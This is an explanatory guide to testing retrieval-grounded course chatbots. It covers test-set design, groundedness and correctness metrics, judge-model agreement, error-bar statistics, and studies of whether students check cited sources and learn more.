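Questions from past students are the best starting point for a test. People who write test questions with the textbook open tend to borrow its words, which makes the search look better than it is. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) built a test from the 1,140 questions that students in a Python course had asked on its online platform in one semester. They drew 200 at random and removed 30 that contained personal information, lacked context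 or were off the subject, such as questions about grades. An expert then wrote a model answer to each of the other 170. The models in this test worked from the student's code and the assignment, not from a textbook, but the procedure suits a grounded chatbot too.

Students will ask a grounded chatbot about grades, so the developer should keep a few of these questions in the test and mark them as ones to refuse if the supplied text doesn't cover them. It also helps to keep the students' spelling and any story they tell before the question, since Thakur and colleagues found that models refused less reliably when a story came first.

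For each question, the teacher records the passage that contains the answer, the points a good reply must make, and the errors that would make it fail. Entries for the invented finance textbook might look like this:

| Question | Expected passage | A good reply | A reply fails if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "whats the point of a company keeping loads of cash" | Page 212, first sentence | Explains that debts are easier to meet when credit is scarce | Drops the condition about credit |
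| "How much cash should a firm hold?" | None | Refuses, and offers what page 212 contains | Gives any amount |
| "Why does cash guarantee survival?" | Page 212, first sentence | Corrects the premise | Accepts the guarantee |
| "What does cash earn, and how much should we hold?" | Page 212, second sentence, for the first part only | Answers the first part and refuses the second | Answers both parts or refuses both |

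The teacher has to check the book itself to confirm that it doesn't answer a supposedly unanswerable question, because a failed search doesn't prove that. Real questions that went beyond the book are the most useful, and a teacher can make more by altering answerable ones, as Muhamed and colleagues did for RefusalBench. For example, deleting page 212 from a copy of the text turns "What does holding cash help with?" into a question the chatbot should refuse. If the chatbot still gives the usual answer, and no other page contains it, the answer came from the model's own knowledge.

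A language model can write the alterations, but a person should check them. An expert who examined a sample of RefusalBench's altered questions rejected 7 per cent in one part of the test and 12 per cent in the other, even though four models had already approved them. In the part based on single passages, models approved 91.0 per cent of their own alterations and 82.1 per cent of those by other models. The models were worst at removing information and creating ambiguity, so a teacher may need to write those two kinds by hand. The set should also include questions with a small flaw that doesn't prevent an answer, because an overcautious chatbot will refuse them.

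The developer should hold back some of the test questions for the final test. If the developer rewords the prompt twenty times to fix the same fifty questions, the prompt will end up suited to those fifty and may not work as well on others.

Running each question several times is also worthwhile. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) first used a setting that makes a model choose its likeliest next word each time, which should give stable answers. One test case got the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite answer in all three runs six days later. He then switched to normal settings and five runs per question. Repetition needn't cost much. Van Mullem and colleagues paid about half a US cent per answer with Gemini 3 Flash, so running all 170 questions once cost about 84 cents, not counting the judge model.

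### Scoring each step separately

The developer needs a score for each part of the system because a single overall mark doesn't show which part caused a failure. The retrieval score is the share of answerable questions for which the expected passage reached the model. Groundedness measures how well the passages support the answer, and correctness measures how well the answer matches the teacher's expected points. The developer counts missed refusals (answering a question the chatbot should have refused) separately from false refusals (refusing one it should have answered). If the chatbot cites its sources, the developer also measures citation recall and precision.

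Correctness takes the most work to score because it requires reference answers from the teacher. RAGAS, a widely used software package for testing systems that retrieve passages, can score groundedness without them. According to *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026), which describes a tutor used in several courses, RAGAS also needs no reference answer to score whether a response addresses the question, but its two search scores do require one. A developer may therefore measure only groundedness and miss a response that faithfully explains the wrong page.

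The combination of scores often suggests where to look:

| Expected passage reached the model? | Groundedness | Correctness | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | High | Low | The search found another page, and the model explained it accurately |
| No | Low | High | The model answered from its own knowledge |
| Yes | Low | Low | The model misread the page or added false details |
| Yes | High | Low | The text is wrong, the reply left out an expected point, or the teacher's entry needs correcting |

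A perfect correctness score isn't a realistic target, but a developer can set a fairer one by scoring some of the answers a course's teachers have already given. Van Mullem and colleagues did this for 134 of the questions, using the expert's model answers for comparison. The teachers, who had been working under time pressure, averaged 2.9 points out of 5, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.3.

### Tracing one bad answer

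Suppose the chatbot fails on "Is there any downside to holding lots of cash?" It replies that it couldn't find one in the passages it searched, although page 212 states that cash earns a low return. The developer opens the record of this question and follows the page through the system:

1. The stored text of page 212 is complete and readable, so the extraction worked. But the program has cut the page between its two sentences and stored them as separate passages.
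2. The search received the student's question unchanged, so the rewriting step isn't to blame.
3. The sentence about debts ranked second in the search results, and the sentence about the low return ranked eleventh.
4. The program passed the best eight passages to the model, which therefore never received the drawback.
5. The developer gives the model both sentences by hand and asks again. This time it answers correctly.

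The cut caused this fault. A developer who looked only at the reply might have blamed the refusal rule and weakened it, which would have left the fault in place and made the answers to other questions worse. After moving the cut, the developer should rerun every question in the set, because new passage boundaries can change the other results.

Supplying the right passages by hand, as in the last step, separates faults of the search from faults of the model. Shapiro and Lindemann did the same with CourseChat's twelve stored cases. They gave the existing tutor and the candidate the same passages and earlier messages, so differences between their answers could not come from the search.

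### The groundedness score

To calculate groundedness, a person or a judge model splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one against the passages:

groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims

Suppose a student asks about the advantages and drawbacks of holding cash. The model receives page 212, page 340 on dividends, and an invented page 215 with figures for two firms. Its answer makes eight claims:

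| Claim in the answer | Supported by |
|---|---|
| More cash makes debts easier to meet when credit is scarce | Page 212 |
| Cash earns a low return | Page 212 |
| Firm A earned 1.2 per cent on its cash in 2024 | Page 215 |
| Firm B earned 2.4 per cent | Page 215 |
| Both firms kept most of their cash in bank deposits | Page 215 |
| A firm can return cash to its shareholders as dividends | Page 340 |
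| Paying a dividend reduces the firm's cash | Page 340 |
| Most firms hold enough cash for three months of expenses | Nothing |

Seven of the eight claims have support, so the groundedness score is 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875. The unsupported claim is the one a student is most likely to act on, but the formula gives every claim the same weight. Padding the answer with eight more supported facts about dividends would raise the score to 15 ÷ 16, or about 0.94, without removing the unsupported advice.

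A judge model does this work in two requests. In the first, it rewrites the answer as a list of short claims, replacing words like "it" with what they refer to. In the second, it receives the claims and the passages and marks each claim as supported or not. Ordinary code then does the division. Both stages can introduce errors. If the list drops "when credit is scarce" from the first claim, the judge will check a statement the chatbot never made. The judge also receives only the retrieved passages, so it will mark a true claim as unsupported if the evidence is on a page that the search missed.

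Correct refusals can lower the score as well. Mohammadi tested this with three-part questions about immigration, university admissions and software, including some parts that the supplied material didn't cover. He checked 20 answers by hand and found no unsupported claims in five of them, but RAGAS gave all 20 less than full marks. It had counted advice, calculations from supplied figures, and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. The developer should therefore score refusals separately, and remove paragraphs labelled "Not from the textbook" before measuring groundedness.

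Judge models also miss claims that go slightly further than the text. When Mohammadi told Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the material, they nearly stopped filling gaps from their own knowledge. Most of the remaining errors were overstatements, such as "the score needed is 6.5" where the material had "most programmes require 6.5". He then marked 30 parts of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge, agreed with him on 20, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed on 22. When he reread the ten disagreements with Haiku, he found three overstatements that it had missed, three close paraphrases that he had marked too harshly, two cases where the judge had been right, and two that could go either way. His own mistakes suggest that people also find it hard to tell a slight overstatement from a fair paraphrase.

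The choice of judge can affect which chatbot looks better. Without the text-only instruction, the share of parts handled correctly was 10 percentage points higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Llama 3.1 8B when Haiku was the judge. With Sonnet as the judge, the difference disappeared. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but it was also more lenient in general, and the test had only 30 cases, so the cause is uncertain. A developer choosing between two models should score both with more than one judge, preferably from different companies.

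### KITE's two very different scores

Jain and colleagues tested KITE, their tutor for an algorithms course, on 58 questions drawn from the course's slides and textbook, each with an instructor-verified reference answer. GPT-4o-mini scored KITE's responses, which averaged 0.85 for groundedness but only 0.45 for factual correctness.

Factual correctness compares the claims in an answer with the claims in the reference answer:

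factual correctness = 2 × matching claims ÷ (2 × matching claims + extra claims + missing claims)

The eight-claim answer about cash shows how the two scores can differ. Suppose the teacher's reference answer contains just two points: cash helps with debts when credit is scarce, and it earns a low return. The chatbot's answer contains both, plus six extra claims, so its factual correctness is 4 ÷ (4 + 6), or 0.40. Five of the six extra claims come from the textbook, yet each lowers the score as much as the unsupported one.

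Jain and colleagues explain KITE's low score in a similar way. They say that their tutor paraphrases and elaborates, and that answers score lower when they differ from the single reference answer in wording, framing or level of detail. They add that their evaluation didn't isolate the cause. Their explanation is plausible, but answers with real mistakes would also score low, and we can't tell from these averages whether the answers were wrong or just worded differently.

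They prefer a third measure, answer similarity, on which KITE scored 0.76. It compares the embeddings of the two answers, so it may miss contradictions. "Cash earns a high return" and "Cash earns a low return" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings will probably be close. An instructor could settle the matter better by reading the lowest-scoring answers and marking each extra claim as true or false. A developer who finds a similar gap can do this for 58 questions without much trouble.

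KITE's groundedness scores varied a lot between questions, with a standard deviation of 0.21, so the true average could plausibly be between 0.79 and 0.90. All 58 questions had reference answers, so the test doesn't show whether KITE refuses when the course material contains no answer.

### Does a score of 0.97 mean "hallucination-free"?

In *From Surface Learning to Deep Understanding*, Ostrowska, Kukla and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant for the learning platform Moodle that answers from materials the teacher has uploaded. They say it delivers "hallucination-free" education and report groundedness scores of up to 0.97, measured with RAGAS.

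Taken at face value, a score of 0.97 means that three claims in a hundred lack support. If every answer contains eight claims and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer has at least one unsupported claim is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22 per cent. Unsupported claims often come in clusters, so the real share of affected answers may be smaller. The assistant's mode for quick, factual answers scored 0.92, so on the same assumptions about half of its answers would contain an unsupported claim. The judge may have wrongly marked some of these claims as unsupported, given how RAGAS treats advice and refusals.

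The score of 0.97 also comes from the best settings the researchers found for science subjects. The highest score from several settings is usually partly luck, so the same settings would probably score lower on new questions. The paper doesn't give the number of test questions. It also doesn't report any questions that the materials couldn't answer, which are the most likely to make a model use its own knowledge.

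The other evidence comes from 18 people, mostly students, who tried the assistant and rated its resistance to hallucinations at 4.44 out of 5. They could notice an absurd answer, but a plausible addition to the course notes would be hard to spot without checking every sentence. The rating is therefore good evidence that the assistant seemed trustworthy. Together, the results suggest that most of its claims have support, but they don't show that it is free of hallucination. The paper lists systems "fully free from hallucination" as future work.

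### Automatic checks that bad answers can pass

Shapiro and Lindemann used twelve live questions as a quick check on CourseChat. A program looked for certain keywords in each reply and examined its citations. Six models passed all twelve, including Llama 3.1 8B, the model already in use. In the test with stored passages, however, Llama 3.1 8B made false claims about accounting and attributed an equation to an exercise that didn't contain it.

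If a check for the finance textbook looks for "cash", "debts" and a citation, the reply "Cash guarantees that a firm can pay its debts (p. 212)" will pass, whether or not the textbook supports that claim. Shapiro and Lindemann call their check necessary but not sufficient. It did detect broken connections. Two other models failed all twelve questions because a fault in the way the software ran them left their replies empty, so their scores don't show that they lacked the knowledge.

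They also tried an entailment check, using a program that labels each statement as entailed, contradicted or neutral. Page 212 entails "Cash earns a low return" and contradicts "Cash earns a high return". The statement "A firm with 100,000 euros in cash can repay a debt of 80,000 euros" is neutral because the page neither supports nor contradicts it.

The developer then has to choose which labels to block. CourseChat's proposed threshold for contradictions missed both original errors it was meant to catch, although the program detected simplified versions of some errors. The false part of a real reply is often within a long, mostly accurate explanation, which may be why the simplified versions were easier to detect. Checking one claim at a time might help.

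A stricter check would also block neutral statements, which the text neither entails nor contradicts. But an invented teaching example also received the neutral label, so this check would remove the chatbot's worked examples along with its unsupported claims. Labelling the examples in advance lets the program check them another way, for instance by recalculating their numbers.

Before relying on any such check, a developer should test it on known errors, in their original wording, and on good replies that include invented examples. A check that catches only clear-cut contradictions will give the developer false confidence.

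### How many questions are enough

Suppose a chatbot passes all twelve questions in a test. If its true failure rate is *f* and the questions are independent, the chance of twelve passes in a row is (1 − *f*)¹². With a failure rate of 22 per cent, that chance is still about 5 per cent. The test can therefore rule out failure rates above 22 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence, but nothing lower. For *n* questions without a failure, the highest rate that remains possible is

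*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Questions, all passed | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A developer needs 299 questions without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Medical researchers face the same problem with side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut for estimating the upper limit of the rate in samples of more than 30, which is to divide 3 by the number of people. For 100 questions without a failure, the upper limit is 3 per cent.

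Each kind of failure needs its own count. If a set of 300 questions includes 30 unanswerable ones and the chatbot refuses all 30, that shows only that its rate of missed refusals is probably below 9.5 per cent. A small course may never collect the 299 unanswerable questions needed to show a rate below 1 per cent, but it can use 59 to test for a rate below 5 per cent, as long as it claims no more than that.

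Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using the most common formula for error bars when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of passes and *n* is the number of questions. When every answer passes, *p* is 1 and the error bar has zero width, so even twelve passes out of twelve would wrongly imply that the chatbot never fails. They recommend the Wilson interval, which free statistical software can calculate, or a Bayesian method. For twelve passes out of twelve, the Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to about 24 per cent. For two failures in 100 questions, it runs from about 0.6 to 7 per cent.

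All these calculations assume independent questions. Ten questions about page 212 aren't independent, because the chatbot could fail all ten if that page was badly extracted. Bowyer and colleagues show that treating such questions as independent makes the error bars too narrow. Five runs of one question have the same problem, so they help measure how much the answers vary but don't count as five questions. A developer should spread the questions across the whole course and prefer new questions to more repetitions.

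### Do judge models agree with teachers?

A judge model makes it affordable to score hundreds of answers, but only if its marks resemble a teacher's. Plain percentages of agreement can mislead. Suppose a teacher and a judge each pass 90 of 100 answers, and they agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on about 82 by chance, because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

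Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judge agreed with the teacher 90 per cent of the time but passed five of the ten answers that the teacher had failed.

The gap is common in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on three sets of general questions. In the best-known set, where the judge picks the better of two replies, 85 per cent agreement with human experts corresponded to a κ of about 0.48. Two of the judges almost always gave the same verdict when asked again, but strongly favoured a reply because of its position in the pair. A developer who uses a judge to compare an old and a new version of a chatbot should therefore present each pair of replies in both orders.

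The results from education vary with the task. Van Mullem and colleagues compared their judge with an expert on 100 answers, marked from 0 to 5 for how well they covered the main teaching points. The judge gave the same mark as the expert on 55 per cent of the answers and was within one point on 92 per cent. Weighted κ, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.66. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions using the same 100 answers, so it may agree less well with the expert on new ones.

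Judges can do better with a detailed marking scheme. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a model gave 130 separate marks to programming homework from five students. Its agreement (κ) with the two instructors was 0.87 and 0.84, compared with 0.77 between the instructors. Five students are too few to show that the model marks better than a teacher, but the result suggests that clear criteria make agreement easier.

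Tasks that require interpretation are harder. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked three models to diagnose the difficulty behind pupils' replies in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. The models' agreement (κ) with the labels two researchers had settled on ranged from 0.52 to 0.60. The models agreed with each other much more, at 0.76 to 0.78, so they shared many of the same errors. A pass from all three judge models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The two researchers' own agreement was also only moderate (κ = 0.59) before they discussed their differences.

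Studies of groundedness show that a judge model's average mark can match people's even when their marks for individual answers differ. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), people gave 100 answers from a working retrieval system an average of 4.78 out of 5 and the judge gave them 4.82, but the correlation between their marks for individual answers was only 0.59. *ragR* (2026) found RAGAS averages within 0.09 of human ones in three tests of 30 questions, with larger differences on single questions. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers to general questions. Their scores had a correlation of 0.96 with each other and just over 0.77 with the judge's. A judge model is therefore more dependable for estimating a chatbot's average than for deciding whether one answer is safe to show. None of these studies had teachers mark whether a course chatbot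 kept to its text, so a school should compare its own teachers' marks with the judge's.

With a sample of answers marked by hand, a developer can also correct the judge's overall score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

corrected pass rate = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

where *p* is the share of answers the judge passes, *q*₁ is the share of good answers it correctly passes, and *q*₀ is the share of bad answers it correctly fails. In the example with 100 answers, the judge passed 85 of the 90 good ones and failed five of the ten bad ones, so *q*₁ is 0.944 and *q*₀ is 0.5. If it then passes 86 per cent of 500 new answers, the corrected rate is 0.36 ÷ 0.444, or 81 per cent.

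Their method also gives an error range, here about 63 to 96 per cent. The range is wide largely because the teacher's sample contained only ten bad answers, too few to show how often the judge detects them. Marking more bad answers would narrow the range far more than having the judge score another thousand answers. The sample should include answers from every model being compared, because *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge may make different errors on different models.

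### A release checklist

Shapiro and Lindemann set several targets for CourseChat, including support for at least 95 per cent of factual claims and a usefulness rating of 4 out of 5 from teaching staff. They reported openly that they hadn't yet shown that it met either. A developer can decide on such targets before the final test and release the chatbot only after completing this list:

1. Include real student questions, unanswerable questions and partly answerable ones from every part of the course. Check in the book itself that the unanswerable ones have no answer there.
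2. Run the final test on questions that nobody used while adjusting the prompt or the search.
3. Report retrieval, groundedness, correctness, missed refusals and false refusals separately, each with its number of questions and an error range.
4. Have a teacher read every failed answer and a random sample of the passed ones, looking for dropped conditions and for words such as "always" or "guarantees" that the text doesn't justify.
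5. Compare the judge model with a teacher's marks, and repeat the comparison after any change of judge or marking instructions. State which judge produced the scores, how many answers the teacher marked and whether the scores are corrected.
6. Try every automatic check on real errors and on good replies with invented examples.
7. Test whole conversations, including follow-up questions, an earlier wrong answer and a student who insists on a mistake.
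8. Test every model that students might reach.
9. Save the search query, the retrieved passages, the draft and the final reply for each test question, so that someone can trace a failure.
10. Record the versions of the model, the system prompt and the course text, and rerun the test when any of them changes.
11. Give students a way to report a bad answer, name the person who will read the reports, and add each confirmed error to the test set.

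## How students use grounded chatbots and check their sources

Tests before release can show whether a chatbot keeps to its text, but not what students will ask it, whether they will open the pages it cites, or whether they will learn more with it than without it.

### What students ask, and when

Reports from three university courses describe ordinary use of grounded chatbots. Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows* describes NeuroBot TA, which Thomas Thesen and Soo Hwan Park built for a medical-school course on neuroscience and neurology. It answers from selected textbooks, lecture slides and clinical guidelines. *Alan* (Seshadri, Berrachid and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot with clickable citations for a first-year programming course at the University of Toronto. *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (O'Regan and Kokaram, 2026)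 covers an assistant for a master's course at Trinity College Dublin.

| Chatbot | Students | Recorded use | Survey replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroBot TA, Dartmouth | 190, over two years | 360 conversations | 143 |
| Alan, Toronto | 251 registered, out of 453 in the course | 2,217 questions, late January to April | 40 |
| Trinity's assistant, Dublin | 43 | 1,889 questions in seven weeks | 36 |

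The Dartmouth count comes from *A Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Teaching Assistant for Personalized Self-Directed Learning* (Thesen, 2026) and amounts to fewer than two conversations per student. Trinity's students averaged 44 questions each. Averages hide large differences between students, though. At Toronto, about 100 students asked only a few questions, while about ten asked 50 or more each. Because those ten wrote at least 500 of the 2,217 questions, counting how many students ask about a topic gives a teacher a better picture of what the class finds hard than counting questions does.

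Use rises sharply before deadlines and exams. At Trinity, students asked 724 of the 1,889 questions on the day of an open-book exam that allowed the assistant, 564 of them during the exam. Toronto's students asked most around noon and between 10 p.m. and midnight. Advice to ask the lecturer is little help late at night, so the pages listed in a refusal matter most then. The course text needs to be complete and tested before the exam period, when a fault will affect the most students and they will have little time to notice it.

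About 63 per cent of the questions to Alan were about concepts, such as how to count the digits in a number, 17 per cent were about lab exercises, and 7 per cent were about practical matters such as office hours. Students at Dartmouth also asked about course logistics, and Thesen recommends adding documents that cover them. Trinity's assistant also needed the current date in its context, because a model can't work out which exam is next from the timetable alone.

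According to Dartmouth, students used NeuroBot TA mainly to check facts and seldom for long discussions. These students did not check the chatbot's answers further, so a wrong answer is more serious than it would be in a brainstorming tool.

The students surveyed were generally satisfied, but their ratings should be read with caution. Alan's users rated its helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5 overall, 4.2 for conceptual questions and 3.7 for problem-solving. Only 40 people replied, about one in six of those who registered, and students who liked Alan were probably more willing to answer. If the other 211 would have given it 3.0, the average for all registered students would be about 3.2. At Trinity, 36 of the 43 students replied, earning 1 per cent of their grade for taking part. They rated the assistant's benefit to their learning at 4.22, but gave only 2.78 when asked if they would choose it over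 a human tutor. At Toronto, the number of forum posts per student stayed close to the previous year's, so Alan seems to have added to human help without replacing it.

### Complaints about the limits of the text

Some Dartmouth students were frustrated when NeuroBot TA couldn't answer questions beyond the course materials. Thesen considers this a basic trade-off, because restricting the chatbot to those materials makes students trust it but also makes it less useful. Dartmouth adds that students frustrated by these limits may turn to general chatbots, whose sources nobody has selected.

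Alan was weaker on open-ended questions and hand-drawn diagrams. Seshadri and colleagues attribute this to its limited access to images and to the rules that kept it from reasoning beyond the course material, neither of which a better search would fix.

In informal trials, O'Regan and Kokaram often found ChatGPT's answers as good as their own assistant's, even on specialised topics. Their assistant did better on private information, such as the date of a quiz, and on recent changes. For example, it gave the current commands for a video program that students needed for an assignment, and ChatGPT didn't. A teacher with limited time should therefore put the course documents into the chatbot first, and worry less about general explanations that students can get elsewhere.

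### BLADE's three quizzes

Jayaweera and colleagues tested BLADE, the assistant whose system prompt forbids outside knowledge, with 85 volunteers from a course of about 200 at the University of Florida. They randomly divided the students into three groups, and everyone took three quizzes of about six multiple-choice questions each. Students could use only BLADE for one quiz, only the course materials for another, and both for the remaining quiz, where they could choose between the chatbot and the text. Each group had these conditions in a different order, and monitoring software blocked other tools such as ChatGPT.

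The resources students were given made no significant difference to their scores. One reason may be that many students didn't use them. When BLADE was the only resource, 56.5 per cent used it, and when the course materials were the only resource, 43.5 per cent used those. If BLADE raised its users' scores by 10 points out of 100, the average for everyone with access would rise by less than 6 points, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

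Scores did differ according to what students chose to use:

| Resources used | Average score |
|---|---|
| BLADE only | 70.3% |
| Course materials only | 66.3% |
| Neither | 66.1% |
| Both | 62.1% |

Jayaweera and colleagues estimate that students who used both scored about 15 points lower than those who used only BLADE, after adjusting for quiz difficulty and differences between students. That is slightly less than one question on a six-question quiz.

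Students chose whether to use both resources, and a student who is stuck has more reason to look in a second place. The result therefore doesn't show that students should stop using the book. The analysis accounts for students who are generally weaker, but not for a student who finds a particular quiz hard. Jayaweera and colleagues mention this explanation, and also that combining sources may be mentally demanding. Only 18 students used both, so the estimate is also imprecise.

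The same figures give a rough idea of how often students compare a chatbot with its source. When both resources were available, 24 students used only BLADE and 18 used both BLADE and the materials. More than half of BLADE's users therefore never opened the text it cited, even though they were taking a quiz. The other 18 may have opened it for reasons other than checking. These numbers come from what students reported afterwards, because the researchers didn't record whether anyone followed a citation.

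### Do citations lead students to check, or only to trust?

The most direct measurements come from general chatbots that cite web pages. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to question nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers. They didn't mention the references, so that any checking would be the students' own idea. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22 per cent and a click rate of about 12 per cent. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, and students often accepted an answer without looking at its references.

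The study had only twelve students, and none had to rely on the answers to pass an exam. Mouse movements also miss anything a person reads without pointing at it. But the students were asked to judge accuracy, which should have encouraged checking, so the rates might well be lower in everyday use.

People report more checking than these figures suggest. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and 14 said they always did. The rest said they sometimes did, usually by searching online or reviewing the sources the chatbot gave.

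The researchers then showed 5,151 adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer, about caring for a house plant, calculating an acceleration or dosing a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong physics answer, for example, multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing. People rated correct answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones, at an average of 3.78 versus 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. Icons showing that the answer had sources made no significant difference to these ratings. Nobody could open the sources in a screenshot, so the experiment didn't test whether reading them would help.

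Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an answer, though some still relied on answers too much. A citation can therefore help a student only if they read the passage, understand it and compare it with the answer. The comparison will reveal an overstatement, but it won't show whether the model drew its answer from that page.

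In 2025, Bristol Medical School encouraged 284 second-year students to use Google's NotebookLM with six guides to clinical examinations. *Medical Students' Perceptions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models* (Athavale, Cresswell and Huffman, 2026) draws on interviews with two of them and survey replies from seven others. One interviewee thought that NotebookLM more or less solved the problem of hallucinations, but also described comparing answers with the textbook and lecture slides. Of the seven survey respondents, four rated it reliable and three were neutral, including two who had rarely or never used it.

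Nine volunteers can't represent 284 students, and the researchers had no access to records of what anyone did. The interviews are useful mainly as an account of how a careful student might reason. Choosing the documents gave the interviewees a sense of control, which made them more confident in the answers.

Some of this trust is reasonable. A student who has opened ten citations and found them all accurate has some evidence that the chatbot is reliable, and nobody checks every fact in a textbook. But ten accurate citations are still compatible with an error rate of up to 26 per cent, by the same formula that applies to a test without failures. Students also tend to start by asking for basic definitions, and the answers reveal little about how the model will handle the lecturer's own method in week nine.

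According to Dartmouth, Thesen warns that students often lack the expertise to recognise a hallucination. One of Alan's users was "sure" that the chatbot had the most accurate definitions in the course. The definitions may have been accurate, but the survey measured confidence, and Seshadri and colleagues give no accuracy score to compare it with. Overall, the evidence suggests that citations make many students more trusting and lead only a minority to check the sources.

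### Do students learn more?

A student can be satisfied with a chatbot and learn nothing from it, so an exam taken later without the chatbot is a better measure of learning than satisfaction. Researchers usually report the effect on exam scores in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.23 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile.

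Tutors that retrieve course material have had disappointing results so far. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* reports a semester-long randomized experiment with about 450 undergraduates, some in person and some online. The tutor had no significant effect on interest, confidence, engagement or achievement. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, which may describe part of the same experiment, also found no difference from conventional teaching in an introductory marketing course. Students who used the tutor more did no better than those who used it less.

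A shorter experiment had a better result. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students textbook material to prepare for an exam with a financial or other reward. Some also had an AI tutor, either throughout or only after a period of reading alone. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who had it from the start did better than those who had to read first. The control group had only the textbook, so the gain could have come from having any tutor, grounded or not.

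General chatbots have produced a similar range of results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 572 students in Nottingham had a short lesson in Esperanto and then practised. Students who practised with ChatGPT attempted fewer questions than those who could only browse the web, and scored about the same on a later test without help. In two other experiments, groups with ChatGPT scored 0.40 and 0.52 standard deviations higher on unaided exams. These figures can't be compared with those for grounded tutors because the subjects and the length of study differed too much.

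Testing whether grounding itself helps would require three groups of students: one with a grounded tutor, one with the same model but without the course text, and one with no tutor. None of these trials made that comparison. According to Jayaweera and colleagues' summary of a 2024 introductory psychology study by Slade, Hyk and Gurung, students retained more with a grounded tutor than without help, though possibly less than with a stronger ungrounded model. If the models differ in strength, the comparison can't isolate the effect of grounding. A good exam for a three-group trial would include points on which the course differs from other textbooks.

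How students use a chatbot may matter more than whether they have one. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) ran two randomized experiments with a course-specific version of ChatGPT in an econometrics course of about 300 students in Chile. Before the midterm, emails encouraged a randomly chosen third of the students to try it. Reported use rose by 11 percentage points, but grades didn't improve. Before the final exam, a new random half of the students received three emails on how to learn with it, which suggested working step by step, asking for practice questions and feedback, and verifying the answers.

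The advice raised final-exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations and the chance of passing the exam by 12 percentage points. Scores improved on questions that required written reasoning, with no detectable effect on multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice tests such as BLADE's quizzes may therefore not measure some of a chatbot's benefits to students. Gallegos varied the advice and not the grounding, but a teacher using any chatbot can send similar emails at almost no cost.

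The largest trial also suggests that the design of the teaching matters. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) had instructors build AI tools for their own classes, with 7,200 students in all. Scores on exams without AI were 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations higher than in classes that waited a term for the tools. Course evaluations didn't improve, which is another reason not to judge a chatbot by satisfaction alone. Most classes combined several kinds of tool, such as tutors, role-plays, simulations and course guides. The trial was too small to separate their effects, so it can't show whether keeping to a text contributed to the gains.

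Students in those classes valued tools that matched their course. Of the 1,414 who described what they liked, 23 per cent mentioned tailored content, and of the 1,157 who suggested changes, 20 per cent wanted a closer match to the course. These answers support putting course material into a chatbot, but they don't show whether it should be forbidden to use anything else.

### Showing the passage and stating the limits

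If few students click, the program should show the evidence without a click. For a question about holding cash, it can show the two sentences from page 212 of the invented finance textbook beside the answer, with the cited one highlighted. The student then sees that cash earns a low return even if the answer mentioned only the benefit. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29, who preferred excerpts tied to particular claims because these took less effort to check. One said she probably wouldn't open a source if she were in a rush. Nobody has yet tested whether this layout helps students catch more errors in a course chatbot.

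A chatbot should also state its limits before the first question, as Thesen recommends. The message could be this short:

> I answer from the textbook, the syllabus and the lecture slides up to week 6. I can't read the diagrams. I sometimes misread a page, so compare my answer with the passage beside it.

A label such as "From the textbook, p. 212" is better than a general one such as "reliable" because it gives the source of an answer without implying that the answer is right. Dartmouth's developers are considering a mixed system that would mark answers from the course text as highly reliable and carefully add information from outside it. Adding this information could reduce frustration, but the "highly reliable" label could discourage students from checking answers. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so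 she wouldn't need to.

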